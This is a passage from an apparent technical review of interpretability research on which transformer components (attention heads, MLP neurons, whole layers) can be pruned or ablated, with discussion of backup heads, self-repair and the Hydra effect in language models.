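| | Eight multiple-choice tests (average) | HumanEval (programming) | GSM8K (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 34.8 → 34.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 |
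| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 75.0 → 54.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 |

Removing these heads barely changed the multiple-choice scores, but Qwen3-4B lost nearly two thirds of its maths score. A maths solution runs over many tokens, and one early mistake can ruin the rest, so small errors probably accumulate in a way that a multiple-choice test can't detect. This also casts some doubt on the 70% figure for OPT-66B, since Bansal and colleagues measured only accuracy on short tasks.

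Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, can show damage that accuracy does not show. When Sok and colleagues removed 25% of the heads from Llama-3.1-8B, its average multiple-choice accuracy fell by only 4 points, but its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

The sink score still did better than the alternatives on most tests. Removing 12.5% of heads according to weight size lowered Gemma-3-4B's score on the multiple-choice tests to 54.3%, and removing them according to a combination of weights and activations lowered it to 59.4%. Only 10–13% of the heads selected by either the sink score or the weight-size ranking were selected by both.

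Sok and colleagues use sinks to explain why later layers are easier to prune than earlier ones, a common finding in pruning research. In all three models, sink heads are concentrated in the later layers, where removing a head has the least effect. The researchers hypothesize that the model has largely finished interpreting the text by then, so many heads have nothing to add and attend to the first token.

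The evidence for this is a correlation that doesn't hold everywhere. Llama's early layers also have high sink scores, yet removing heads there sometimes reduces accuracy. In the other two models, early heads have low scores but are still mostly dispensable. Sok and colleagues also mention a cause other than sinks: in these architectures, each block's contribution shrinks relative to the residual stream with depth, so deleting a late block changes the stream less.

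Even a model with many sink heads needs some attention in most of its layers. Sok and colleagues removed attention from 23 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers, choosing those with the highest average sink score. That is 68% of the model's heads, close to the share that OPT-66B could lose, but perplexity rose from 10 to about 2.5 million and multiple-choice accuracy fell almost to chance. One likely reason for the gap is that removing a whole layer's attention also removes its useful heads, though the two experiments also differ in model and ranking. The first token also matters, even though many of the heads that attend to it are expendable. Sok and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with the marker in that position got much worse without it.

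### Replacing heads with short programs

Instead of deleting a head, a reader could keep it and replace its attention pattern with a simple rule. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tested this on GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. They showed another language model examples of a head's attention weights and asked it for a short Python program that predicts the weights from the text alone. A program might put all the weight on the previous token or link an adjective to its noun. For each head, they then chose the program that best matched it from all those written for that model's heads.

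To test the programs, they ran the model with a program's attention weights in place of the head's own. They kept the head's value and output matrices, so the program determined only where the information came from. They replaced the best-matched heads first and compared the result with setting the same heads to zero in the same order. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by an average of as little as 16%.

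In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with programs worked better than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were gone, after which the programs did better. Hayes and colleagues infer that the first heads in the order are largely attention sinks, which can be removed with little effect. The heads replaced later do useful work, and the programs preserve some of it.

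The comparison may somewhat overstate how well the programs work. The usual objection to zero ablation is that it removes a constant offset that later components may rely on. A program that attends to the first token preserves the constant vector that a sink head adds, so it can do better than deletion even if it captures nothing about the prompt. Mean ablation would be a fairer comparison, but Hayes and colleagues compared their programs only with zero ablation and with deliberately wrong programs.

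Giving heads the wrong programs did far more damage than deleting them. When Hayes and colleagues gave each head a random program of a different type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads changed. So a head that is safe to delete may not be safe to alter. This is probably because a sink head forced to attend to ordinary words starts copying information into the residual stream that later layers don't normally receive.

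In GPT-2, replacing attention heads with programs and deleting them gave nearly the same scores on multiple-choice tests until about half the heads were gone, although perplexity differed between the two methods from the start.

### Training the attention edges away

Even a useful head may need only a few of its attention edges, the connections between token positions. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training already trained models to use as few of these edges as possible.

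They put a gate on every edge. For a head with query qᵢ at position i and key kⱼ at an earlier position j, the gate is open with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The head then computes

output at i = sum over j of gateᵢⱼ × attentionᵢⱼ × valueⱼ

A closed gate sets the edge to exactly zero, whereas an ordinary softmax can only make it small. The new formula can use the original weights unchanged, so training can start from the existing model.

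Training minimises the expected number of open gates while requiring the model's loss on ordinary text to stay at or below a target. A multiplier enforces this limit by rising when the loss is above the target, which gives prediction more weight, and falling when the loss is below it, which lets training close more gates. Draye and colleagues set the targets slightly above the original losses, at 3.50 (originally 3.48) for GPT-2 and 2.29 (originally 2.25) for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Both models' losses finished within 0.01 of their targets.

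On average, GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The GPT-2 texts were 64 tokens long, so each head used fewer than ten edges per text, and a given head added nothing at most positions. An ordinary head can't switch off in this way, because its attention weights must add up to one. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token fell to about zero from the sixth layer onwards, as we would expect if attention sinks exist to absorb unwanted weight.

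Retraining also made the circuits smaller. Draye and colleagues ranked heads and edges by activation patching, then kept the fewest top-ranked ones that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. To copy a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the retrained one needed 9. On the other tasks, which included versions of the Mary-and-John task, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

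Draye and colleagues take these results to suggest that much of attention's computation is redundant. They directly show only that a model with very few attention edges can predict text about as well as the original. The training, which took a week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo-7B, changed the weights as well as the gates, so the other 99% of edges may have contributed to the original's predictions.

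Draye and colleagues compared GPT-2 before and after the retraining. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same. They also compared the edges each retrained head used with the same number of its strongest original edges, and only 5–10% matched, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. They conclude that the training reorganises the computation and doesn't just remove unimportant edges, so a small circuit from the retrained GPT-2 can't stand in for a circuit of the original.

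## MLP neurons and whole layers that can be removed

Heads are a small minority of the nodes in a neuron-level graph, so most of the pruning has to come from the MLP neurons.

Some neurons, called dead neurons, never activate on any text that researchers have tried, so we can delete them from the model permanently. Many more neurons activate on only a small share of texts. When one of these is inactive on a prompt, it is an idle component for that prompt. We can leave it out of that prompt's graph, but deleting it from the model could change the output on other prompts.

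### Dead neurons

The clearest measurements come from models that use ReLU, a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A neuron whose output is exactly zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so deleting it doesn't change the model's output.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for neurons that stayed at zero across more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia articles, code, maths problems and medical abstracts. They tested the OPT family, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead, meaning they never activated on this text. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

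Their explanation is that early layers mostly deal with shallow patterns, such as particular words. These patterns are few enough that a wide layer can give many of them their own neurons. The active neurons in the early layers fit this account. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that activate almost only on one to five tokens, usually variants of a single word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Later layers must represent a much wider range of meanings, which would keep all their neurons in use.

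A neuron that never activates in a sample may still activate elsewhere. If we treat tokens as independent, a neuron that doesn't activate on any of 20 million tokens could still have an activation rate of up to about one in 7 million (at 95% confidence). OPT's training text had 180 billion tokens, so a neuron activating at that rate would have done so about 27,000 times during training. Voita and colleagues accept that some of their dead neurons may detect patterns too rare to appear in their data.

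Checking a neuron's weights is a firmer test of whether it is dead. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that in a language model trained with ReLU, many neurons had input weights less than a thousandth of the average length. Normalisation gives the vector entering an MLP block a standard size, so no text can produce more than a tiny activation in such a neuron. The test can miss other dead neurons, such as one with ordinary weights and a large negative offset.

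OPT's 350-million-parameter version uses ReLU but has no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues point out that it applies layer norm after each block, while the rest of the OPT family applies it before.

### Neurons that are active on few inputs

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured the share of neurons active on a given token in T5-Base, a Google encoder-decoder model. In an untrained ReLU network, about half the neurons are active, meaning their output is above zero. In the trained T5-Base, about 3% were active on average, ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12% in the densest.

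T5-Base has 3,072 neurons per layer, like GPT-2 small, so about 90 of them are active on a typical token. Counting only active neurons reduces the number of neuron pairs between two such layers from 9.4 million to about 8,000. This pruning is exact because the omitted neurons have activations of zero.

Hardly any of these neurons are candidates for permanent deletion. Li and colleagues counted how often each neuron in T5's first layer activated over 409,600 tokens. About 93.5% of them activated on less than 10% of tokens, but none was dead. The least active neuron activated on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times, so it would probably have looked dead in a sample a tenth of the size.

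Nor does rare activation show that a neuron detects something rare and meaningful. Li and colleagues also trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active in those models too. They suspect that the training process itself pushes activations down, whatever the data. (A neuron at the other extreme, active on nearly every input, would appear in every prompt's graph and explain little about any of them.)

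### Why current models need a threshold

Most current models have gated MLP blocks with a smoother nonlinearity than ReLU. The most common version is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) notes is used in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. With x for the normalised input and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, its neurons have the activations

(x W_up) ⊙ SiLU(x W_gate)

where SiLU(z) is z times a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as z becomes more negative. At z = −5, SiLU gives about −0.03. The result gets very close to zero for large negative inputs, but it almost never equals zero.

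*Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) measured squared-ReLU and SwiGLU neurons in one model. About 86% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, compared with about one in 85 million of the SwiGLU activations.

Pruning a SwiGLU model's graph therefore requires choosing a cutoff below which an activation counts as zero. The same paper tested a range of cutoffs by removing the smallest activations from a SwiGLU model. Perplexity rose from 13.97 to 14.02 with the smallest 50% removed, to 14.32 with 70% removed and to 14.96 with 80% removed. Because perplexity rises smoothly, these results don't point to a particular cutoff.

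Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, set the cutoff separately for each vector of activations. They keep the activations with the largest absolute values until these add up to a chosen share p of the total. Suppose five neurons have activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10. With p = 0.8, the rule keeps the first two and sets the other three to zero, for a sparsity of 60%. They then lower p to find the model's critical sparsity, which is the highest sparsity it reaches before its accuracy falls below 99% of the original value.

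They tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5 without retraining them. Larger models generally had a higher critical sparsity, so the share of neurons that a graph can omit tends to grow with model size. The number of neurons left in the graph can still increase. Li and colleagues found that wider T5 models had a smaller percentage of active neurons but a larger number of them.

Critical sparsity also varied between tasks. LLaDA-8B has the architecture of Llama 3 8B but generates text differently from GPT-style models. Its critical sparsity ranged from about 51% on one commonsense test to 83% on another. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that a cutoff tuned on one dataset may not suit another. A researcher who borrows a cutoff from a different task could delete neurons that matter for the prompt being studied. The 99% criterion is also lenient, because it depends only on accuracy.

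Retraining can bring the exact zeros back. *Stochastic activations* reports that switching a model from SiLU to ReLU late in training made 80% of its activations zero, but the model became worse than its competitors. Switching randomly between the two functions during training gave high sparsity and competitive performance. A graph of the retrained model would be easier to prune, but it wouldn't describe the original model.

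### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large block. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them per token, so it doesn't compute 94% of a layer's neurons for that token. We can omit these neurons from the token's graph without a cutoff or any error.

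Many neurons in the chosen experts are also nearly idle. Szatkowski and colleagues found that Qwen's experts tolerated about as much sparsity as ordinary MLP blocks. If half the activations in the 8 chosen experts could be removed, about 3% of the layer's neurons would remain, close to the figure for T5.

The router can send other tokens to the experts that are unused for one token, so a graph of a whole prompt may need many more experts than a graph of one token. Researchers also have to explain the routing itself, because a graph of only the chosen experts shows what they added to the residual stream but not why the router chose them. A small change in the stream could make the router choose a different expert.

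### Removing whole layers

To remove a layer, researchers pass the residual stream straight from the layer before it to the layer after it. This removes the layer's attention and MLP outputs from the stream, which changes the input to every later layer. The damage should be small if the layer barely altered the stream.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this idea to choose which layers to remove. To remove n consecutive layers, they compared the stream before and after every possible run of n layers, using the angle between the two vectors at the last token:

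distance = (1/π) × arccos(cosine of the two vectors)

Vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0, and perpendicular ones have a distance of 0.5. Gromov and colleagues averaged the distances over many texts, removed the run of consecutive layers with the smallest average, and then briefly trained the model to repair the mismatch where the remaining layers met.

As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, hardly changed at first and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came after the removal of about 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. The deeper layers, except for the last one, were usually the easiest to remove.

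*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored each layer separately and removed the lowest-scoring ones without any retraining. The score, Block Influence, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output. Removing 9 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers lowered its MMLU score only from 45.4 to 44.0.

Men and colleagues also suggest why deep layers change the stream so little. Almost all current models normalise the input to each block but not the stream itself. In a randomly initialised model of this type, every block's output has about the same size, while the stream's length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. A block's output is therefore half as large relative to the stream at layer 64 as at layer 16. Their proof covers only untrained models, but they measured the same pattern in trained ones. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a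 related account, the "curse of depth", in which deep blocks pass their input through almost unchanged and so contribute little to training.

According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that the pattern of redundant layers in Llama and Qwen models changed substantially with the objective used to select them. A layer that one study calls redundant may therefore be needed for other purposes.

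### What the later layers do

To test what each layer contributes, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the outputs of later layers and the model's final probabilities changed. Most of their measurements used ten school maths problems.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers, but it changed the final probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier one. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens. The predictions that the logit lens extracted from the residual stream also began to approach the final ones around the middle of the model, which is consistent with these results. The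 researchers infer that the later layers work largely independently of each other, each adjusting the prediction for the current token.

So a pruned graph could probably keep the late layers as nodes, with their edges to the output, but omit many of the edges between those layers.

The result is compatible with the high MMLU scores of models that have lost their late layers, because Csordás and colleagues measured changes in the whole probability distribution, not just in accuracy. Similarly, Gromov and colleagues found that after the brief repair training, the model's error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily as they removed layers, even while its MMLU score stayed flat.

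Csordás and colleagues also expected models to use their later layers more on harder problems, because a model needs further layers to build on intermediate results. They found no such pattern on maths problems of increasing difficulty or on questions that required more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended their approach to Qwen2.5 models and found that the models underused their depth across sizes, training methods and tasks. It also reports that its measures, especially those based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

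### Which abilities fail first

Knowledge tests are among the last to show damage from layer removal. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K (school maths problems) and HellaSwag (a commonsense test) began to fall as soon as they removed any layers. When Men and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2-7B, it kept nearly all of its MMLU score, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. The larger Llama-2-13B lost a similar share of its layers, and its summarisation score fell less, from 23.5 to 17.6.

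One possible explanation, which Men and colleagues suggest, is that small errors accumulate when a model has to write many tokens. This also fits the damage that removing attention-sink heads did to long maths solutions. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, while scores on HellaSwag, which is multiple-choice, fell immediately.

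In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested pruned models on arithmetic that doesn't require a long answer. They asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing 25% of the layers reduced average accuracy across three model families from 72.5% to 29%. Fine-tuning on answers written by the original models raised it to only 51.1%. The pruned models had become worse at arithmetic itself, so errors that build up over a long solution can be only part of the problem.

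The losses on full maths problems were larger. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.3% to 0.9%, and Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1%. After Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights on similar problems, the two models reached only 51.5% and 65.2%.

They also removed layers one at a time. Removing some layers made almost no difference, while removing others caused a sharp drop in maths or programming performance. The positions of these critical layers varied between models. Removing layer 23 of Qwen, for example, made it write many programs with unmatched brackets. In Qwen and Llama, the text was still mostly fluent near the sharp drops, so a reader could easily miss the damage. Summarisation survived the removal of most single layers. This doesn't conflict with Men and colleagues' result, since they removed nine layers at once.

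As with heads, the layers that a graph can omit depend on the task. A graph of how a model recalls a fact might omit a layer that a graph of how it does arithmetic would have to include.

### Calculating how many components to keep

The methods above rank components but leave the number to remove up to the researcher. Wang, Guralnik and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Model Pruning*, propose a formula for it (this is yet another Wang). It works with any importance score. They first divide each component's score, ignoring sign, by the total, so that the N resulting shares ω₁ to ω_N add up to one. The number to keep is then

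N_eff = 1 / (ω₁² + ω₂² + … + ω_N²), rounded down

The formula would keep all 144 heads of GPT-2 small if their scores were equal, and only one if a single head had the entire score. Four components with shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1/0.36 = 2.8, so the method keeps the top two. Ecologists use the same quantity to measure the effective number of species in a community.

A gradient-based score gave GPT-2's 144 heads an N_eff of 141, and removing the other three raised perplexity from 34.9 to 35.2. A score based on the size of each head's output weights gave an N_eff of 134, and removing ten heads raised perplexity to 37.1. By both scores, GPT-2 appears to have few redundant heads, whereas the studies of other models removed 20% to 70% of the heads.

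The choice of score may explain part of the contrast. Michel and colleagues multiply each entry of a head's output by its gradient, add up the products, and then take the absolute value, so positive and negative products can cancel. The version used here takes the absolute value of each product before adding them up, which prevents this cancellation and probably makes the heads look more alike. Perplexity rose sharply when Wang and colleagues removed more heads than the formula allowed, but the next setting they tested kept only about 106 heads, so it may be safe to keep somewhat fewer than 141.

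On Llama models, they pruned individual weights instead of neurons or heads. When they ranked weights by size, the formula removed about 36.6% of them, raising average perplexity by 0.75 and lowering accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Removing a fixed 50% raised perplexity by 2.98 and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. With a better ranking that also takes activations into account, the formula removed 40%, but removing 50% was about as good, since accuracy fell by 1.4 points in both cases. The formula could therefore have removed more weights without a further drop in accuracy.

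The 36.6% figure is also little evidence about Llama in particular. It was nearly the same in all seven models, from 36.58% to 36.70%, although they ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. If weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the formula keeps a share of 2/π, or 63.7%, and removes 36.3%. An untrained network with random bell-curve weights would therefore give almost the same figure. N_eff measures how unevenly the scores are spread, which need not match how many components the model can do without.

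The result also depends heavily on the score used for ranking. In VGG16, an image classifier, the formula removed 59.5% of the weights when Wang and colleagues ranked them by size and 2.1% when they ranked them by estimated effect on the loss. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original both times. They applied the method to neurons only in small image classifiers, so they haven't yet estimated how many neurons a language model needs.

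### Components that are too important to remove

Removing some components does far more damage than their size would suggest. When Men and colleagues removed the MLP block from the last layer of Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 12.35. Removing the attention block from the same layer raised it only to 7.65. They suggest that the last MLP block works as part of the output step, which would explain why layer-pruning methods usually have to keep the final layer.

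In the most extreme case, removing a single weight from Llama-7B increased perplexity more than a hundredfold and reduced accuracy on multiple-choice tests to about the level of guessing (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). Removing thousands of other unusually large weights lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. This "super weight" is in the down projection of an early MLP block, so it is one entry in the fixed vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream.

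The super weight produces a huge value in one entry of the stream, and that value persists through most of the later layers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already described such values. A model has only a handful of them, often at the first token, and they can be 100,000 times larger than a typical activation. Setting a few of them to zero ruined Llama-2-7B, but replacing them with their averages made almost no difference, because they barely change from one text to another. Sun and colleagues link them to attention sinks, since later heads concentrate their attention on the tokens that carry them.

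The neuron that produces such a value would therefore look essential under zero ablation but unnecessary under mean ablation, and activation patching would probably miss it too. A researcher can leave it out of a prompt's graph as long as its average contribution is kept, but deleting it from the model would destroy the behaviour the graph is meant to explain.

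## Why removing a component may leave the output unchanged

When removing a component seems to leave the output unchanged, the component may have been inactive on that input, like a neuron with an activation of zero. Alternatively, another component may have been having the same effect, or a backup component may have taken over after the removal. A later component may also have been cancelling the removed component's effect, so the removal eliminated both the effect and the cancellation. Finally, the test may not have detected the change, as when a multiple-choice score stays flat while the model's probabilities shift.

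If the removed component was active, it contributed to the calculation, so a graph without it may give the right output but misdescribe how the model computed it.

### Two heads that each suffice

Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name. The right name leads the wrong one by 4 logits if at least one head is working and by 0 if neither is. Removing either head alone leaves the lead at 4. A test that removes one component at a time therefore gives both heads an importance of 0, although removing both reduces the lead to 0. Gradient scores can fail in the same way, because a slight change in one head's output makes no difference while the other is working.

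The test works better if the researcher repeats it after each removal. With A gone, removing B lowers the lead from 4 to 0, so B now has an importance of 4 and stays in the graph. But B is in the graph instead of A only because the researcher happened to test A first.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* calls this arrangement an OR gate and contrasts it with two others. In an AND gate, the later component needs both inputs. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. With the same two heads, the right name's lead would be:

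| | Both heads present | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| AND | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Removing both heads lowers the output by 4 logits in every row. But the importances measured by removing one head at a time add up to 0 for OR, 8 for AND and 4 for ADDER, so they give the right total only when the heads' effects are additive.

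The direction of activation patching determines which gates a search can find in full. Putting contrasting values into a normal run misses OR edges, and putting normal values into a contrasting run misses AND edges. The paper combines the two searches, labeling an edge AND if only the first finds it, OR if only the second does, and ADDER if both do. The two searches must keep about the same number of edges, or the larger circuit's extra ADDER edges will be mislabeled.

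The AND, OR and ADDER labels matched the effects of removing edges from GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Removing two edges into an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one edge into an OR gate did little damage, and removing two edges into an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. The edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same known role, while AND gates usually combined heads with different roles.

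OR gates also help explain why repeated searches return different circuits. One method that learns which edges to keep produced 1,000-edge circuits that varied with the random seed. On average, two circuits differed by about 90 more edges when the method patched in only the first direction than when it patched in both. So some of the differences between runs probably come from arbitrary choices between interchangeable edges.

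### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known backup components are in the Mary-and-John circuit. Three heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%. Other heads then raised the logit of "Mary" directly, and the researchers called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two copied "John".

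Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups took over. When they removed the name movers, the lead fell from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was sustaining the lead, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their normal outputs. The lead then fell by a further 0.57 logits. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as we would expect if the two groups partly duplicate each other.

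Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are undetectable in the intact model. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed, so no score built from these quantities can distinguish them. They propose measuring each head's effect with and without the name movers, then ranking the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

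The method requires the researcher to know which components to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the backups no longer stood out. The method also worked less well on heads other than the name movers. Across 12 tests on four groups of heads, its ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

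### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* found compensation in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B, on a different task. The 1,209 prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top token.

*The Hydra Effect* compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit, measured with the logit lens while holding the final rescaling factor fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes after replacing the layer's output and letting every later layer recalculate. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should usually be at least as large, because damage to one layer can also disrupt later ones.

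Two changes in the later layers explain the gap. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more, while other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this response the Hydra effect. The late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less after an ablation. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The attention response mattered more when the ablated layer was early. By layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLP blocks.

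These two changes match different reasons on the original list. The growth in layer 20 looks like a backup taking over, while the MLP blocks change because a cancellation has ended.

### How much of a single head's effect comes back

Removing a whole attention layer is a large intervention, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single heads while the models processed ordinary text. They measured the compensation, which they call self-repair, as

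self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to a token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.5. The self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, so the rest of the model made up for three quarters of the head's direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many of the later heads of Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens, and in models from other families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it restored almost none of the lost logit, and on others the logit ended up higher than before the removal. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the final loss. So no fixed correction, such as doubling every measured effect, would recover a head's original contribution.

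Repair is incomplete, so removing a head still gives some indication of its importance. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they would stand out even after losing a large fraction of their measured effect. Heads near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified.

Part of the repair comes from layer norm and doesn't require any later head or neuron to change. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final layer norm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, and no later component changes, then

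change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution, because the divisor shrank by about 2%.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer norm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure rough. The choice of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, replacing its output with values from other text shrank the divisor 91% of the time, while replacing it with zero shrank the divisor every time. Layer norm seems to matter less for the backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the effect of removing a backup still grew by about 80% as much as it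 did when the rescaling could change.

Neurons that cancel a head's output are another source of repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, one of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's contribution on more than 40% of the tokens examined. However, the neurons responsible vary between texts. For one Pythia head, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

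Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can produce combinations of activations that no real input would. Some apparent self-repair may therefore be a side effect of the experiment, as the part due to layer norm seems to be.

### Whether backups switch on

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components which appear to compensate for a removed one were already opposing it in the intact model, rather than staying off until something failed, as the word "backup" suggests.

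Removing a component completely can't show whether another component switches on in response or was already opposing its signal, because it compares only two conditions. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then changed those neurons' activations in steps, from their normal values to their values for a matching statement with the opposite answer. The output of a component that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise, while the output of one that was already opposing the signal should change in proportion to it.

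The responses to the signal were close to linear, and lines fitted to three signal levels predicted the responses at levels in between fairly well. Of 81 later units, such as single neurons, 68 changed reliably with the signal, and 52 of those moved against it. Some of these units ended up supporting the right answer, which is still consistent with opposition because opposing the main neurons helps the right answer once those neurons push towards the wrong one.

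The researchers chose the 81 units because their output vectors pointed towards or away from words about truth, so 52 out of 68 is not an estimate for the whole model. In GPT-2 small, though, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task also followed a straight line, and all seven moved against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup name movers do not switch on. Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant, but their figures partly support that conclusion. The eight heads already contributed 0.57 logits before any name movers were removed, and their contribution grew gradually as more were removed.

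So at least some backups are probably active components with a reduced output, and it may be possible to find them without removing anything. In the four larger models, the alignment between the main neurons' output vectors and a later unit's input weights predicted the strength of the unit's response (rank correlation 0.73) but not its direction.

### Repair in larger models

Most of the detailed evidence on self-repair comes from small models, which may repair themselves more than large ones. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task. In each model, the study removed the heads that copy the right name until the lost direct contribution reached 0.5 logits. The rest of the network compensated for slightly more than the whole loss in the 410-million-parameter model, but for only 0.12 of the 0.5 logits in the 12-billion-parameter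 model.

The repair has three parts that add up to the total. The first is layer norm, and the second is the combined change in all the other heads and MLP blocks. The third comes from copy-suppression heads, which attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. When the copying heads are removed, there is less to suppress, so these heads lower the logit by less. In the smallest model they normally subtracted 1.1 logits, so weaker suppression could restore a lot, but in the largest they subtracted only 0.2.

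The largest model still had useful backups. In a separate test that removed about 0.85 logits, Gupta and colleagues held the model's strongest backup heads at their normal outputs, and the final loss grew from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. The backups' help was harder to see in the total because other heads changed too, and they suggest that some of these changes cancelled out.

A component that looks unimportant in a small model because of strong repair may therefore look important in a larger one, even if it does the same job in both. But the comparison covers only one task, and the decline in repair was not perfectly steady across model sizes.

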